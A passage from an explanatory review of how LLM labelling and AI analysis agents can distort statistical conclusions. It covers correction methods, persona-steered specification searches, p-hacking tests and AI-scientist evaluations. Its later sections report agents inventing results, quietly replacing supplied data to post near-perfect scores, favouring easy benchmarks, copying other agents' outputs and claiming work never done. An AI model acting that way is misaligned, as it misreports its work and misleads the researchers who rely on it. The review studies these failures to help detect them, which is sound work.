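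These rates depend on how many configurations a dishonest researcher can try, and 18 models with at least five prompts each give at least 90 configurations. With only the seven best models, false positives were feasible for 69.7% of hypotheses and false negatives for 68.1%. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers choose their configurations before seeing any results and report the results from every configuration.

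In a review of 93 papers on using models for annotation in social science, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions. More than half of those 85 didn't discuss validating the model, and only four papers in the whole review mentioned that labelling errors could lead to false statistical conclusions.

### Does the 31% still apply?

The estimate has weaknesses besides the age of the models. Baumann and colleagues treat the human result as the truth, so if the human labels give a p-value of 0.051 and the model's give 0.049, that counts as a false positive, although the two analyses barely differ. They report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. Another weakness is that they removed texts on which human coders disagreed, which probably made the labelling easier than in a real study.

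The hypotheses could have raised the risk. About half of them compared texts with and without a keyword, and the keyword may affect a model's labels. If "Trump" makes a model more likely to label a tweet as hostile, its errors will differ between the two groups being compared. Researchers also rarely choose a model at random. Picking the most accurate model on a hand-labelled sample reduced the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

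All 18 models came out in 2024 or 2025, in the GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, and developers have since released several newer generations. Larger models did better in the study, but with diminishing returns. For Llama models, the risk fell by nearly 14 points between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but by only 5 between 8 billion and 70 billion. It is reasonable to expect a lower risk with today's best models, but not to assume that it is close to zero.

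Timoneda and Vallejo Vera provide some evidence from newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4. They took three political datasets with human labels and ran the same regression on the labels from ten combinations of model and prompt. In the dataset of legislators' tweets, the human labels indicated that Republicans were slightly less uncivil than Democrats, but all ten combinations indicated the opposite, eight of them with statistical significance. The worst combination, a smaller version of GPT-5.5 with no examples in its prompt, mislabelled 48% of the tweets, and its mistakes depended heavily on the legislator's party.

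The other two datasets gave better results. One study measured whether articles conveyed a political threat and how this had changed over the years. GPT-5.5, with examples and step-by-step reasoning, came close to the human estimate, though other models overstated or understated the change. In the other study, on attack advertisements, the best models matched the human result, and the choice of model made little difference. Three datasets are too few to update the 31% figure, but they show that a current model can still reverse a finding. They also show how hard it is to predict when this will happen, since the same researchers used much the same models and methods each time.

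Human labels can also be questionable, because people disagree about what counts as uncivil. When every model fails on the same category, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest checking the instructions given to the coders as well as the models.

### One set of labels is one draw

The same configuration can produce different labels each time it is run. Coqueret and colleagues examined how this variation affects final results by having models classify the sentiment of company filings, then using the classifications in regressions.

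Like Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, they conclude that researchers should treat a model's outputs as draws from a distribution rather than fixed measurements, and they propose a standard for reporting those outputs. Outputs from a commercial service still vary for other reasons when deliberate sampling is turned off, so the regression estimate from one set of labels is only one of those the same procedure could have produced.

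In the comments example, suppose 100 comments on each site are borderline and the model flags each of them in half of its runs, while the average rates stay at 21% and 25%. The gap between the sites would then typically move by about 0.7 points from one run to the next. A gap needs to be about 3.7 points to be significant, so roughly a third of the runs would show no significant difference. A researcher who ran the model once would not know that her conclusion depended on the run.

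She could remove nearly all of this variation by averaging many runs, but the average would approach a gap of 4 points, which is still false.

Similar accuracy from run to run does not guarantee a stable estimate. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that a few changed labels can move a regression estimate if they belong to texts with a strong influence on it, even when the F1 score hardly changes. They therefore recommend checking how the final estimate varies between runs, as well as the accuracy.

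### Correcting the estimate with human labels

If people label a random sample of the texts, the researcher can measure the model's average error and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general method for means, regression coefficients and other quantities. For a simple rate, the estimate is

corrected rate = mean model label over all texts + mean of (human label − model label) over the hand-labelled sample

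The idea is older than language models, and survey statisticians call it the difference estimator. It makes no assumptions about how the model works, how good it is, or why it made its mistakes.

The researcher could take another 200 comments at random from each site, label them by hand and have the model label them too. The table shows what she would find on average.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
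| Mean model label in the main 1,000 comments | 21% | 25% |
| Comments the model flags in the extra 200 | 42 | 50 |
| Comments people judge hostile in the extra 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Mean human label minus model label | −1 point | −5 points |
| Corrected rate | 20% | 20% |

The false difference is gone. In any real sample, though, the correction would be a little too large or too small, and this adds uncertainty. The standard error of a corrected rate is

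√(σ²f / N + σ²f−Y / n)

where σ²f is the variance of the model's labels over the N main texts, and σ²f−Y is the variance of its errors over the n hand-labelled ones. On site A, the model wrongly flags 4% of all comments and misses 3%, which gives an error variance of about 0.070. On site B, the figures are 8% and 3%, and the variance is about 0.108. Putting the two sites together, the standard error of the difference is

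√(0.166 / 1,000 + 0.070 / 200 + 0.188 / 1,000 + 0.108 / 200) ≈ 0.035

The uncorrected standard error was 0.019. If the researcher used only her 200 human labels per site, it would be 0.040. The correction therefore removed the bias but kept only a small part of the precision the model seemed to offer.

Egami and colleagues developed a closely related method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), for regressions with labels as the outcome. It gives each text a corrected label, called a pseudo-outcome:

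Ỹ = ĝ + (R / π) × (Y − ĝ)

In this formula, ĝ is a prediction of the human label, based on the model's label and anything else known about the text. Y is the human label, R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the text is chosen for hand-labelling.

Suppose the researcher hand-labels 200 of the 1,000 comments from one site, so π is 0.2, and uses the model's label as ĝ. A comment keeps the model's label if nobody labelled it by hand or if the human and the model agree. If the model flagged a comment as hostile (1) and the human judged it harmless (0), its corrected label is 1 + 5 × (0 − 1) = −4. That value is meaningless for a single comment, but it corrects the average. She checked one comment in five, so each mistake she finds stands for about five in the full set, and the −4 offsets the roughly four she didn't check. She can then use the corrected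 labels in her regression as usual.

Researchers train a second model to produce ĝ. They divide the texts into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the human labels in the other parts, so a text's own human label never affects its prediction. Egami and colleagues tried the method on 18 datasets and found that its estimates consistently had low bias and its confidence intervals had the right coverage. When Timoneda and Vallejo Vera applied it to the legislators' tweets, every estimate moved to within about 0.02 of the human benchmark, including the one from the model that had mislabelled 48% of the tweets.

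Both methods depend on how the researcher chooses the texts for hand-labelling. DSL allows her to choose difficult texts more often, as long as every text has some chance of selection and she knows that chance. If she labels whichever texts are easiest to code, the correction no longer works. Egami and colleagues also exclude cases where she can't sample from the texts she wants to study, such as using last year's comments to correct a study of this year's.

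The correction also carries over any bias in the human labels. If the coders misread site B's sarcasm in the same way as the model, the false difference will remain. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite an audit of ten widely used machine learning test sets, in which human labelling errors averaged at least 3.3%. That rate is comparable in size to the 4-point false difference between the two sites.

### Fewer false positives, more false negatives

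Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion. Simply replacing some of the model's labels with human ones didn't help much, and the false positive rate stayed at 30% or more. DSL lowered it considerably. Confidence-driven inference, a similar method in which people label more of the texts the model is likely to get wrong, lowered it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But these corrections also raised the false negative rate, by up to 60 percentage points compared with using the mix of human and model labels uncorrected.

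The news-site example shows where this trade-off comes from. The table gives the probability of a significant result both when the sites are equally hostile and when the true rates are 20% on site A and 25% on site B. The standard errors are for equally hostile sites.

| Labels used for each site | Standard error | Significant when there is no difference | Significant when site B is 5 points higher |
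|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from the model, uncorrected | 0.019 | 57% | 98% |
| 1,000 from the model, corrected with 200 human labels | 0.035 | 5% | 29% |
| 200 human labels only | 0.040 | 5% | 22% |
| 1,000 human labels | 0.018 | 5% | 76% |

The correction reduces false positives from 57% to 5%, but the corrected test misses the real difference 71% of the time. An estimated difference now has to be about 7 points to be significant, compared with less than 4 points before. The earlier threshold was too low because the uncorrected standard error left out the uncertainty about errors in the model's labels.

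Baumann and colleagues suggest using the uncorrected mixture when missing a real effect would be the worse mistake, as in a replication study. This advice calls for caution, since the uncorrected labels in the example detect the difference 98% of the time partly because their bias happens to point the same way. If site A were instead more hostile by 5 points, the measured rate would be 25% on both sites, and the test would find a difference only 5% of the time. The corrected estimate has roughly the same chance of detecting the difference in either direction.

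Labelling more texts with the model would recover little of the lost precision, because a larger N reduces only the first term in the formula for the standard error. The second term depends on the number of human labels. Even with millions of model labels, the standard error of the difference would fall only from 0.035 to 0.030. Raising the number of human labels from 200 to 500 per site would reduce it to 0.027.

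A more accurate model would reduce the standard error further. If it found 95% of the hostile comments on both sites and wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless ones, the standard error would be 0.024. Without a model, the researcher would need about 545 human labels per site to match that, instead of 200. To match the original model, she would need only about 258. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) shows that researchers can also affect precision by keeping the model's probabilities for each label and not just the most likely one. Otherwise, a comment with a 55% chance of being hostile and one with a 99% chance would get the same label, although the model is much more likely to be wrong about the first.

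With a poor model, the basic correction can be worse than the human labels alone. In the example, this happens when the model mislabels more than about one comment in eight, because its errors then vary so much that estimating them loses more precision than its labels add. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera saw a similar problem with the tweets. When they treated a tenth of the tweets as hand-labelled, those labels alone gave a confidence interval 0.25 wide. Adding labels from the best generative model and correcting with DSL widened it to 0.30, and doing the same with the worst model widened it to 0.46.

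They did better by combining three open-weight models. They used a regression, rather than a vote count, to estimate how well each model's labels predicted the human ones, and then applied DSL to the combined prediction. The interval was 23% narrower than with the best single model, and the researcher no longer had to guess which model was best. But for this question the models still added no precision, because the interval was no narrower than the one from the hand-labelled tweets alone.

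Baumann and colleagues came to a similar conclusion on a larger scale. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used model labels. Their test was somewhat unfavourable to the models because in some datasets people had labelled as much as 70% of the texts, which left little for model labels to add. When there were very few human labels, a strong model reduced the overall risk.

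Before paying to label a large collection, a researcher can estimate how much the model's labels would improve precision. If she and the model both label a few hundred randomly chosen texts, she can estimate the variance of the model's errors and compare the precision of the corrected estimate with that of an estimate from the human labels alone. For the news sites, this test would have suggested that 2,000 model labels added about as much precision as 116 more human labels, and she might well have decided to label another 116 comments herself.

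## Letting AI agents choose how to analyse the data

Even with perfectly accurate labels, someone has to choose how to analyse the data. In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams of researchers used the same football data to test whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, attribute such disagreements to the combined effect of many reasonable decisions, not to errors or a lack of expertise.

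A complete set of these decisions is called a specification. In the tone study, the researcher also has to decide whether to measure profit in dollars or as a share of assets, and how to handle a few extreme values. Together with the earlier choices about banks, company size and whether to compare companies with their own past, that makes five decisions. Two options for each give 2⁵ = 32 specifications, and an expert could defend most of them. If tone had no effect on profit and the 32 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 81%. The real chance would be lower, because all the tests use the same reports, but still well above 5%. Baumann and colleagues note that this risk adds to the risk from choosing how to label the data.

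Running every specification by hand is tedious, which limits how far most researchers search for a result they like. AI agents remove that limit.

### Agents disagree too

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) tested whether many AI agents would settle on the best specification, as one might expect because developers train models to give the best answer. They gave each of 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and six questions about how the market had changed.

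The agents disagreed mostly because of a few choices, such as how to measure trading volume. Those that measured it in dollars typically found that it had grown by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found that it had shrunk by 4.6% a year. Both can be true, since share prices can rise while fewer shares change hands, but a report that gives only one answer would mislead readers.

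The underlying model also affected which method agents chose. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet used one statistic, while all those running on Claude Opus used another. Agents tried fewer approaches than people. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study of similar questions, though the wording of the instructions may have contributed. A researcher therefore shouldn't treat agreement between several agents as proof that no other reasonable answer exists.

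Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers comment on each report. In response, 42% of the agents changed what they measured, but the results stayed about as spread out. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports brought many results together, largely because the agents copied those reports. The copying was fairly aimless. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

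### Asking for support

Bertran and colleagues tested whether a user can steer the agents' conclusions. They used the football data, a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, and American survey data on television news and political views. For each dataset, they fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and left the other analysis choices to agents based on four models. Each agent's prompt also included one of five personas, which described the analyst's outlook.

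In pilot runs, some agents had reported invented results or repeated the published football findings from memory without analysing the data. The researchers therefore had an AI auditor check the full transcript of every run. The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models behind the agents, so it sometimes checked work produced by the same model. Of 4,946 runs, 67% passed.

| Persona | What the prompt did | Runs that failed the audit |
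|---|---|---|
| Negative | Called the hypothesis implausible | 21% |
| Standard | Used neutral wording | 23% |
| Positive | Called the hypothesis plausible | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Asked for supporting specifications within conventional practice | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | Openly encouraged a search like p-hacking | 57% |

Agents with the strongly confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis much more often than those with the negative one. The gap ranged from 34 percentage points for the survey data to 66 for the programming trial. Excluding the runs that failed the audit narrowed the gap but did not close it. Support differed only modestly between the negative and positive personas. Telling an agent that a hypothesis was plausible had little effect compared with asking it to find support.

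### Opposite conclusions that pass review

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief could be enough to influence an AI agent's analysis. They used four disputed questions: immigration and support for the welfare state, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each, they wrote two opposing personas, such as a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and one who wanted to relax them. Every persona ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none asked for a particular result.

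Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked for ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten specifications, looked at the results, and planned the next ten. After the last round it chose one of its 100 specifications to report. Twenty agents for each persona produced 160 reports in all.

For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human teams that had analysed the same international survey and stated their own views on immigration. The teams had estimated how support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. On average, the estimates of teams for and against immigration differed by 2.8 percentage points. The corresponding gap between the agents was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. A gap of 0.8 points remained when the researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed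 any real relationship from the data, so analytical choices must have produced it.

Reviewers could not reliably spot the problem. An AI reviewer based on a different model found no major methodological error in 86% of the reports. Three human experts checked each of 40 reports, and at least two of the three passed 78% of them. The experts often disagreed, so these pass rates are rough. More importantly, the reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, much as a journal's readers would, and the summary did not reveal the 99 specifications that the agent had discarded.

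According to the agents' logs, agents with opposing personas got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap then grew from round to round as they explored different kinds of analysis. For example, two agents found a slightly negative relationship between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and adjusted for them. Pro-immigration agents also used migration flows (arrivals minus departures) more, which tended to give positive results, while analyses based on the share of residents born abroad tended to give negative ones. The agents' choice of which specification to report widened the gap further.

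Removing that final choice would not have removed the bias, because even the average result across an agent's last ten specifications leaned towards its assigned belief.

### Why other studies found less steering

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied the same immigration question with newer models. They ran Claude Code on Opus 4.7 and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on GPT-5.5, 20 times each per prompt. With a neutral prompt, the agents' estimates were close to those of human teams on most measures of support for welfare. Claude Code fitted about 53 specifications per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for the human teams.

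When Alizadeh and colleagues wrote in the prompt that the agent believed immigration strongly reduced support for social policies, Claude Code and Codex both changed their methods, but their average estimates hardly moved. The researchers then asked the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates still changed little, but the number of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5.

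Most runs produced many estimates, so the agent also had to decide what they meant together. If two of six measures of welfare support show a significant fall, the hypothesis fails under a rule that requires four, but an agent without a rule can emphasise the two and call the hypothesis supported. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to missing rules, because the number of its plans with an explicit rule fell from 11 to 8. Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because only 12 of the runs asked to favour the hypothesis lacked one, so at least 6 of the 18 supportive verdicts came from runs that had a rule. With the neutral prompt, no run with a rule had supported the hypothesis. A decision rule therefore offers little protection if the agent writes it after being asked for a particular answer.

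Different prompts may partly explain why these results differ from those of Miao and colleagues. Miao and colleagues reminded the agents of their perspective before every round and told them to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible, while Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief only once.

The results also depend on which model the agents use. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated the immigration experiment with the original persona prompts, after correcting a data file that had assigned some respondents to the wrong country. With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With the newer Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant effect in the direction of its persona.

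But the newer models still tended to select significant results. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". A test chosen in advance would be significant about 5% of the time.

| Model | Runs that reported a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
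| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

Most of the analyses would have been sound if the agent had chosen them before seeing the data. When the researchers took programs that Luna had written in a similar test and ran them on fresh data with no effects, only about 4% to 6% of the results were significant.

All the agents except Luna adjusted nearly all of their significant results for the number of tests they had run, typically more than 300. However, none of them used the adjusted p-value for the single finding they returned. A researcher could easily ask for a compelling finding without meaning to ask for p-hacking.

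### Comparing a result with other possible analyses

Miao and colleagues propose a statistic called the m-value (short for multiverse value), which measures how unusual a reported result is among those that other acceptable analyses of the same data would give:

m(t₀) = 2 × min{P[T(A) ≤ t₀], P[T(A) ≥ t₀]}

Here t₀ is the reported result, A is an analysis drawn at random from a declared set, and T(A) is the result A gives. The result is usually a Z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. A p-value is based on how the result would vary if the same analysis were applied to new data, whereas an m-value is based on how it would vary across other analyses of the same data.

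To estimate the m-value, a model writes personas with opposing and neutral views. Several agents then analyse the data under each persona, and the software logs every specification they try. AI reviewers discard specifications with major errors. The m-value is twice the share of remaining results that are at or above the reported one, or at or below it, whichever share is smaller.

Suppose the researcher in the tone study reports a Z of 2.4, which gives a p-value of 0.016. Agents analyse her data and produce 20 acceptable analyses with these Z-statistics:

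−1.1, −0.6, −0.3, 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1, 2.5, 2.8

Two of the 20 results are at least 2.4, and 18 are at most 2.4. The smaller share is 0.10, and doubling it gives an m of 0.20. Her result is fairly high but not extreme, although only three of the 20 analyses are significant at the 5% level. With so few analyses, m can change only in steps of 0.10, so a real application needs many more.

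For the immigration question, 60 agent runs costing about $100 in total produced over 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed review. The middle 95% of their Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9. Values beyond about ±2 are significant, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The corresponding range of estimated effects was 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval from a single analysis, so a reader who saw only one confidence interval would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

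### What the m-value depends on

The m-value can change even if the data and the reported analysis stay the same. If the researcher adds 20 analyses from a sceptical persona, all with a Z below 2.4, her m falls from 0.20 to 0.10. If she instead adds 20 from an optimistic persona and ten of them exceed 2.4, it rises to 0.60. Gunsilius and colleagues criticise this dependence, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the m-value has meaning only relative to a declared set of analyses. When they replaced Claude Code with Codex on GPT-5.4, 93% of the judgements about whether a human result had an m below 0.05 stayed the same. But if newer models do not follow their assigned personas, the same procedure may cover a narrower range of analyses and make more published results look extreme.

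The agents' set of specifications may also differ from the set human researchers use. Of 897 specifications from human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws from the agents' set. Miao and colleagues consider the excess consistent with selective reporting, but people and agents may also favour different methods. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that the agents never generated. A small m-value therefore justifies a closer look at an analysis but is not evidence of misconduct.

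Reviewers also influence the m-value, because they decide which analyses stay in the set. In the experts' check of 40 reports, the AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on only 70%. The AI and the human majority could each have defended their decisions, but they would have kept different analyses and perhaps produced different m-values.

An unusual analysis may also be the right one. Suppose the two highest results in the example came from the only analyses that compared each company with its own past. That comparison removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as how cautious their legal departments are, which could influence the tone of their reports. These two analyses might be the best, yet they would rank as the most extreme by m-value. A correct result will look suspicious if most agents make the same mistake.

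A typical result can also reflect selection. Gunsilius and colleagues asked Luna for a compelling finding on immigration and welfare, and calculated an unremarkable m-value of 0.23 for its answer. But when they repeated the task on subsets of the countries, Luna was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when the evidence for it was at least as strong as in the original result.

### Replaying the agent

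That last comparison comes from a method that Gunsilius and colleagues developed to correct p-values for an agent's selection. It keeps the prompt fixed and varies the data. The researcher draws many random subsamples and runs the original analysis code on each one to see how strong its result would look there. She then has a fresh agent start from scratch on each subsample. If the agents choose the original analysis more often where it looks strong, the original p-value was too low. The correction is

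corrected p = p × a₁ / [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀]

where a₁ is the share of agents that choose the original analysis on subsamples where its p-value is no higher than the reported one, and a₀ is the share on the other subsamples. If the two shares are equal, the p-value stays the same.

In one test, the researchers used data from a well-known study of fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Luna was asked for the most statistically compelling finding and reported a rise in employment with a p-value of 0.025. Fresh agents chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the subsamples where its result was at least that strong and on 7.2% of the others. Correcting for this selection raises the p-value to 0.043. Sonnet 5.5 showed no such selection on these data, although it often did in the employment-programme simulation. Passing one test is therefore not enough to certify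 a model for other tasks.

In that simulation, the correction cut Luna's false positives from 98% to about 5%, but the corrected test also missed many real effects. When the programme had a moderate effect on employment, it detected an effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test specified in advance. The method can also be expensive, since the minimum-wage test needed 3,000 replays. It doesn't cover a researcher who reads the first answer and then rewrites the prompt, because the replays can't repeat her decision.

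### Listing the analyses in advance

Multiverse analysis is an older approach in which the researcher runs all the defensible specifications and reports the whole range of results. Gao and Xiao used agents to do this for ten published papers. One agent listed the possible choices, and another rated them and picked the method for judging significance before any estimate had been calculated. A third ran the remaining combinations, and a fourth checked the code. The analysis cost between $28 and $96 per paper.

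As in the earlier reanalysis of 324 finance papers, the direction of an effect usually held up better than its significance. In one paper, 95% of the specifications had the published sign, but only 3% were also significant. The results also showed which choices mattered. One conclusion held in 58% of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. Readers can then debate which definition is better, which they wouldn't have known to do from an m-value.

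These percentages are not probabilities that a finding is true, because ten nearly identical specifications count ten times and a specification that no agent proposed doesn't count at all. The percentages also depend on the agents' ratings of which choices are valid. In three of the ten papers, the agent rated one of the choices behind the headline result invalid. One paper, for example, had selected its sample using a variable that the treatment could have affected. If the agent was right, the paper has a serious flaw that counting specifications would hide. If it was wrong, the analysis excluded a legitimate choice. A human expert should check such ratings before anyone relies on the percentages.

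### Preregistration

A researcher can also commit to one specification by preregistering it, which means recording the hypothesis and the planned analysis, with a date, before seeing the results. If she fixes everything in advance, neither she nor an agent can choose an analysis because of its result, so an ordinary p-value keeps its meaning.

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. With existing data, a researcher could let an agent search for a significant result and then preregister the analysis that produced it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can run, inspect and revise an analysis with a released model immediately and as often as they like. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, searching through 100 specifications took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. The paper proposes preregistering for a model that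 doesn't exist yet, so that nobody can try it out first. This should help most when the model creates the data, as in the tone study, though scores from older models would still give the researcher some idea of what to expect. It would help less when older models can already analyse the same dataset.

The plan also has to be very detailed. Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce the results of a published study of immigration and welfare. Without the original code, Claude Code matched the published figures exactly less than 1% of the time, even when it had both the description of the methods and the results. Among other things, the paper hadn't explained how to treat the income code 999,996, which meant "no answer". With the code, both agents in the study matched every result except one misprinted in the paper. A researcher who preregisters working code, tested on simulated data,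 therefore leaves an agent far fewer choices than one who preregisters a paragraph of text. She should also write the rule for the final verdict herself and state which result is the main one. In every run of the same study, Claude Code ran more specifications than it had planned, on average 2.6 times as many.

Gunsilius and colleagues object that specifying everything in advance gives up much of what makes agents useful, which is that agents can notice patterns the researcher didn't expect. She can keep some of that benefit by splitting the data. An agent could explore 2,500 of the 5,000 company reports and settle on an analysis, and she could then run the code once on the other 2,500. This would test the analysis on data the agent hadn't seen, but the standard error would be about 1.4 times as large as with the full dataset. She would also have to store the second half where the agent can't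 reach it. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, some agents found and copied other agents' results before the agents were isolated from one another.

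## AI agents that carry out whole studies, and the records needed to check them

Some AI agents choose the question, search the literature, run the experiments, analyse the data and write the paper. Developers often call them AI scientists. Their work is harder to check than a single analysis because a mistake at any step can affect everything after it, and the finished paper may not show what the agent did at each step.

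### From question to paper

The Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced its AI Scientist in 2024 as a system that automates the entire research lifecycle. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked it to find ways to cut the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. They supplied a working program, a set of film ratings and two starting ideas, and the system added ten more ideas. The system ran on a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so the results apply to an early system.

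The AI Scientist first checked whether the ideas were new by searching a scholarly database for keywords. It labelled all twelve as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known way of training models. It also failed to cite earlier papers on one of the starting ideas, "e-fold cross-validation", although those papers used that exact name and were in the database.

Five of the twelve experiments never ran because of coding errors, and some of the others gave misleading results. One of these tested e-fold cross-validation, which is supposed to save energy by testing a model fewer times than the standard method does. The system planned to try two, three, four and five tests, but its code always used two and didn't rerun the standard method for comparison. The new method then appeared to perform better, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because it can only save energy.

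Four of the seven papers the system wrote contained wrong or invented numbers. One presented an algorithm as energy-efficient because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although the algorithm used more memory and nobody had tested whether the one-second difference was due to chance.

A careful expert reader would notice many of the problems in these papers. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for problems that may not be visible in a finished paper. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, a later version of Sakana's system. The systems had to sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". The researchers had invented this task, so the systems couldn't have memorised the answers.

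An AI agent can make its method look good by testing it on an easy benchmark (a standard dataset for comparing methods). Luo and colleagues gave AI agents a list of 20 datasets of varying difficulty, with meaningless names, and asked them to choose four. When the list included the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of The AI Scientist v2's selections came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the scores were left out. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

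Results also look too good if test data leak into training, because the method has been trained on the answers. To detect this, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either system had used the test answers. But in four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated, then reported scores of 97% to 100%. Its papers sometimes didn't mention the replacement. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper.

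The systems' choice of metric, the formula that turns results into a score, was mostly arbitrary. Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid metrics. Agent Laboratory used only one of them in all 20 runs where the instructions listed that metric first, but usually reported both when that metric was listed second. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and chose its own measures instead. The researchers found no evidence that either system deliberately picked the more flattering metric.

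Both systems run several experiments and then select one to develop or report. To test what influenced the selection, Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst results during development had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment 49% of the time, compared with 0% when the scores were real. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Agents made the same kind of selective choice among analyses of the immigration data. If five methods each have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors, the best of them would score about 71.7% on average on 1,000 test cases, and a paper that reported only that method would overstate its accuracy.

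Finally, an agent's paper may not match its code. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 96 collections of code and results from research agents and found at least one such mismatch in 28. The most common were methods that differed substantially from their descriptions (10) and leaks of test data or labels (7). In eight cases, rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers and so didn't reveal the mismatch. An automated reading of the code caught seven of these eight.

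### How small errors add up

If an agent has a 3% chance of making a serious error at each step of a study, its chance of completing 20 steps without one is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. For 100 steps, the chance is only about 5%. To have a 90% chance of completing 100 steps without a serious error, the agent would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

A check after each step can improve these odds considerably. If the agent makes an error with probability e and the check finds and corrects a share c of errors, the chance that all n steps end up correct is

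P = [1 − e × (1 − c)]ⁿ

| Errors that each check corrects | Error rate left per step | Chance that all 20 steps are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 54% |
| 30% | 2.1% | 65% |
| 80% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 95% | 0.15% | 97% |

Checks also raise false alarms. If each one wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, a 20-step study will produce about one false alarm for someone to investigate.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. An agent that misinterprets the question may get many steps wrong in the same way, and a checker built on the same model may misinterpret it too. Even different models can make the same mistakes, as with the tweets that five combinations of model and prompt all mislabelled. A checker might therefore correct 80% of errors but very few of the ones that would change the conclusion.

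### Failure rates in newer tests

Tests from 2026 still find frequent failures. They use different tasks and definitions of failure, so their figures can't show how fast agents are improving.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test called SciIntegrity-Bench, which put agents in situations designed to conflict with research integrity. Of 231 runs, 34.2% failed or produced flawed work. Ordinary research may present fewer such conflicts. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Dense BYOK*, describe their earlier test of nine leading models on real requests from scientists. The most common failure was overclaiming, which occurred in 31.4% of assessments. All nine scored higher for writing quality than for scientific accuracy.

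*Beyond fabrication* (2026) summarises several studies. One attributed most of 114 integrity failures to agents claiming work they had never done or reporting numbers that contradicted their own records. In another, agents worked on research from unpublished conference submissions. They handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers.

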